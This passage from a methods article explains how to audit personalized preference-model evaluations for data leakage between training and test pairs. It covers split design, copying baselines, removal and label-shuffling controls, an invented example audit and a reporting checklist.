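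Their split still allowed other turns from a test conversation into training. Those turns evidently weren't enough to make personalization appear to help in this model. A pair-level split might have made it appear to help, but they didn't test one.

An auditor should check that the method can detect a personal preference when one exists, because a model that can't learn personal tastes at all will also show no drop in accuracy under stricter splits. One study did this by adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data, which raised its method's accuracy from 54% to 83%.

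### Running a copying baseline

The second test uses a copying baseline to measure how many test answers can be copied from the training data. If the baseline scores 70% on a pair-level split, a model could reach that accuracy without learning anything general about its users. Under a conversation-level split, the baseline should score about 50%.

A high copying score doesn't prove that the model copied. The auditor can check whether the model is more accurate on the pairs that the baseline can infer, but those pairs are also easier. In a turn with four responses, the baseline can most often infer the choice between the best and the worst, which is also easy for almost any reward model to predict.

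The baseline should also give only answers that follow logically from the training labels. If it guesses that Ana will choose the shorter reply again based on her last choice, it may be right because she likes short replies rather than because of leakage.

### Comparing pairs with and without related training pairs

The third test can use a single trained model and its test predictions. The auditor takes test pairs of the same kind, such as all the A–C pairs from turns with four responses. A random 80/20 split puts both A–B and B–C in the training set for about 64% of these A–C pairs. Because the split is random, those A–C pairs should be as hard, on average, as the others.

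Suppose the model gets 76% of the A–C pairs right when both linking pairs are in training and 66% when at least one is missing. The ten-point difference would be strong evidence that it is using the chain. Splitting the test pairs by whether any sibling is in training wouldn't work, because only about one in 3,000 pairs from such a turn would have no sibling there.

Amini and colleagues checked a similar comparison against their randomized experiment on dialogue acts. On continuations, where the speaker repeats the previous act, the comparison gave almost the same estimate as the experiment in AMI (0.22 for both) and a similar one in SGD. In STAR, it recovered about 70% of the effect. The simpler comparison is therefore useful, although it can be imprecise.

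The comparison is unreliable when something other than chance determines which pairs have relatives in training. Long conversations supply more relatives, for example, and may cover different subjects. Repeating the split with different random seeds solves this, because the same test pair will have its relatives in training on some runs and not on others. Verhoeven and colleagues used this design to measure what a model gains from training on a pair itself. An auditor can adapt it to measure the gain from a related pair:

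$$G = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{related pairs in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{related pairs not in training})$$

The test pair itself stays out of training in both cases.

The margin of error should reflect the number of users as well as the number of pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. When Gurov allowed for similarities between lines from the same project, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. For preference data, the auditor can repeatedly draw whole users at random and recalculate the result each time.

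### Removing related pairs

For the fourth test, the auditor deletes every training pair that comes from the same conversation as a test pair, then retrains the model. The auditor then restores those pairs, deletes the same number from the user's other conversations, and retrains again. If accuracy falls by eight points after the first deletion and one point after the second, about seven points of the first drop come from losing related pairs rather than from having less data. Amini and colleagues used the same control to trace most of their leak to neighbouring examples.

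The two sets of deleted pairs should be as similar as possible. If one set comes from opening turns with wide gaps between ratings, the other should too. Topic is harder to match, because the test conversation may be the only one in which the user discussed it. It helps to delete pairs in stages, first those from the same turn as the test pair and then those from the rest of the conversation. If other turns about the topic are still in the training data, a large drop at the first stage is unlikely to come from losing the topic.

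This test takes much less work for a language model that receives past choices in its prompt, because the auditor only has to replace the related examples with others and run the model again.

### Shuffling their labels

The last test keeps the related pairs but changes the user's choices in them. The auditor randomly reassigns the ratings within each turn and rebuilds the pairs. Flipping the pairs one by one instead could produce A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible with any set of ratings.

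If the model was copying labels, shuffling them should shrink its advantage to about what it was when the related pairs were removed. If the advantage stays above that level, the text itself may be helping. Amini and colleagues found that even an unlabelled passage from the same dialogue raised two language models' scores on continuations. Shuffling also leaves the winning opening response in the transcripts of later turns, so the auditor has to remove those turns to test for copied labels alone.

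Accuracy can also fall because false labels teach the model the wrong preferences. The control is to shuffle the labels on the same number of unrelated pairs from that user. If both shuffles lower accuracy equally, the test gives no evidence of leakage.

### A fictional audit

In this invented example, a company reports that its personalized model predicts users' choices with 74% accuracy, compared with 66% for a non-personalized model. It claims that this eight-point advantage will hold in new conversations.

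An eight-point advantage is a reason to look closely. In *PerSPL*'s results for seen users on Chatbot Arena, only three personalized models beat an ordinary trained reward model, by between 0.4 and 2.7 points. But two of the same models led by about seven points on Reddit summaries, so eight points isn't impossible.

An auditor retrains both models with equal amounts of data and scores them on the same 5,000 test pairs from 500 users:

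| Split | Personalized | Non-personalized | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-level | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Turn-level | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Conversation-level | 67% | 64% | 3 points |
| Temporal | 66% | 64% | 2 points |

The advantage falls by three points when the model can't use the other pairs from the tested turn, and by two more when it can't use the rest of the conversation either. The remaining point depends on later ratings.

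The other tests also indicate leakage. Under the pair-level split, a copying baseline scores 70%, because it can infer the answer to 40% of the test pairs. The personalized model's advantage is 14 points on those pairs and 4 points on the rest. Removing all pairs that come from the tested conversations lowers its accuracy to 66%, while removing as many unrelated pairs lowers it only to 73%. Shuffling the labels of the related pairs also gives 66%, and shuffling those of unrelated pairs gives 72%.

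Together, these results are strong evidence that most of the original advantage came from related pairs. The best estimate of the advantage in future conversations is two points. If the two models pick different winners in 20% of the test pairs, the margin of error is at least 1.2 points, and more once the auditor allows for similarities within each user's choices. Personalization probably helps a little, but the company can't claim an eight-point advantage.

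The company might reply that its product asks users to compare replies at every turn, so labels from earlier in the conversation would be available. That would be a fair reason to run another test, but it wouldn't justify the five-point figure, because the turn-level split also includes later turns, which the product wouldn't have yet. In the new test, the company would need to predict the user's preference at each turn using only the turns before it.

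### Why a lower score doesn't prove a cleaner split

A stricter split often lowers accuracy, but so does a smaller training set, a harder test or a badly tuned model. A leak can even lower a score. Amini and colleagues' similarity-based classifier copied heavily from neighbouring examples, yet it scored lower overall under a random split than under a clean one in two of three data sets.

*Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for a recommender. The system used a summary of a year of each user's activity alongside their recent history. In one version, the summary stopped 60 days before the present. In the other, it included recent activity, so during training it contained information about items the model was supposed to predict. NDCG was 0.5% lower when the summary included recent activity. The difference is small, but many readers would expect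 NDCG to be higher.

Comparing figures from different papers is an even weaker test for leakage. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe researchers have privately said that a preprocessing bug affected their published figures. Such a bug could explain part of the gap between LoRe's two published accuracies on PRISM, even if both studies split the data identically.

### A reporting checklist

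Most of these tests would be unnecessary or easy to run if papers on personalized preference models reported the following:

- whether the accuracy is meant to apply to the next turn, a new conversation or use some months later
- which unit stays whole, with the number of users, conversations, turns and pairs on each side of the split
- the order of each user's conversations and any cutoff dates
- the data behind every profile, memory and retrieved example, and the data that trained the shared model
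- the method for finding repeated prompts, with separate accuracies for repeated and new ones
- the scores of a non-personalized model and a copying baseline on the same test pairs
- results under at least one stricter split with equal training data, and several cutoffs if the claim concerns the future
- confidence intervals that account for several choices coming from the same user
- a file that gives the user, conversation, turn and side of the split for every pair
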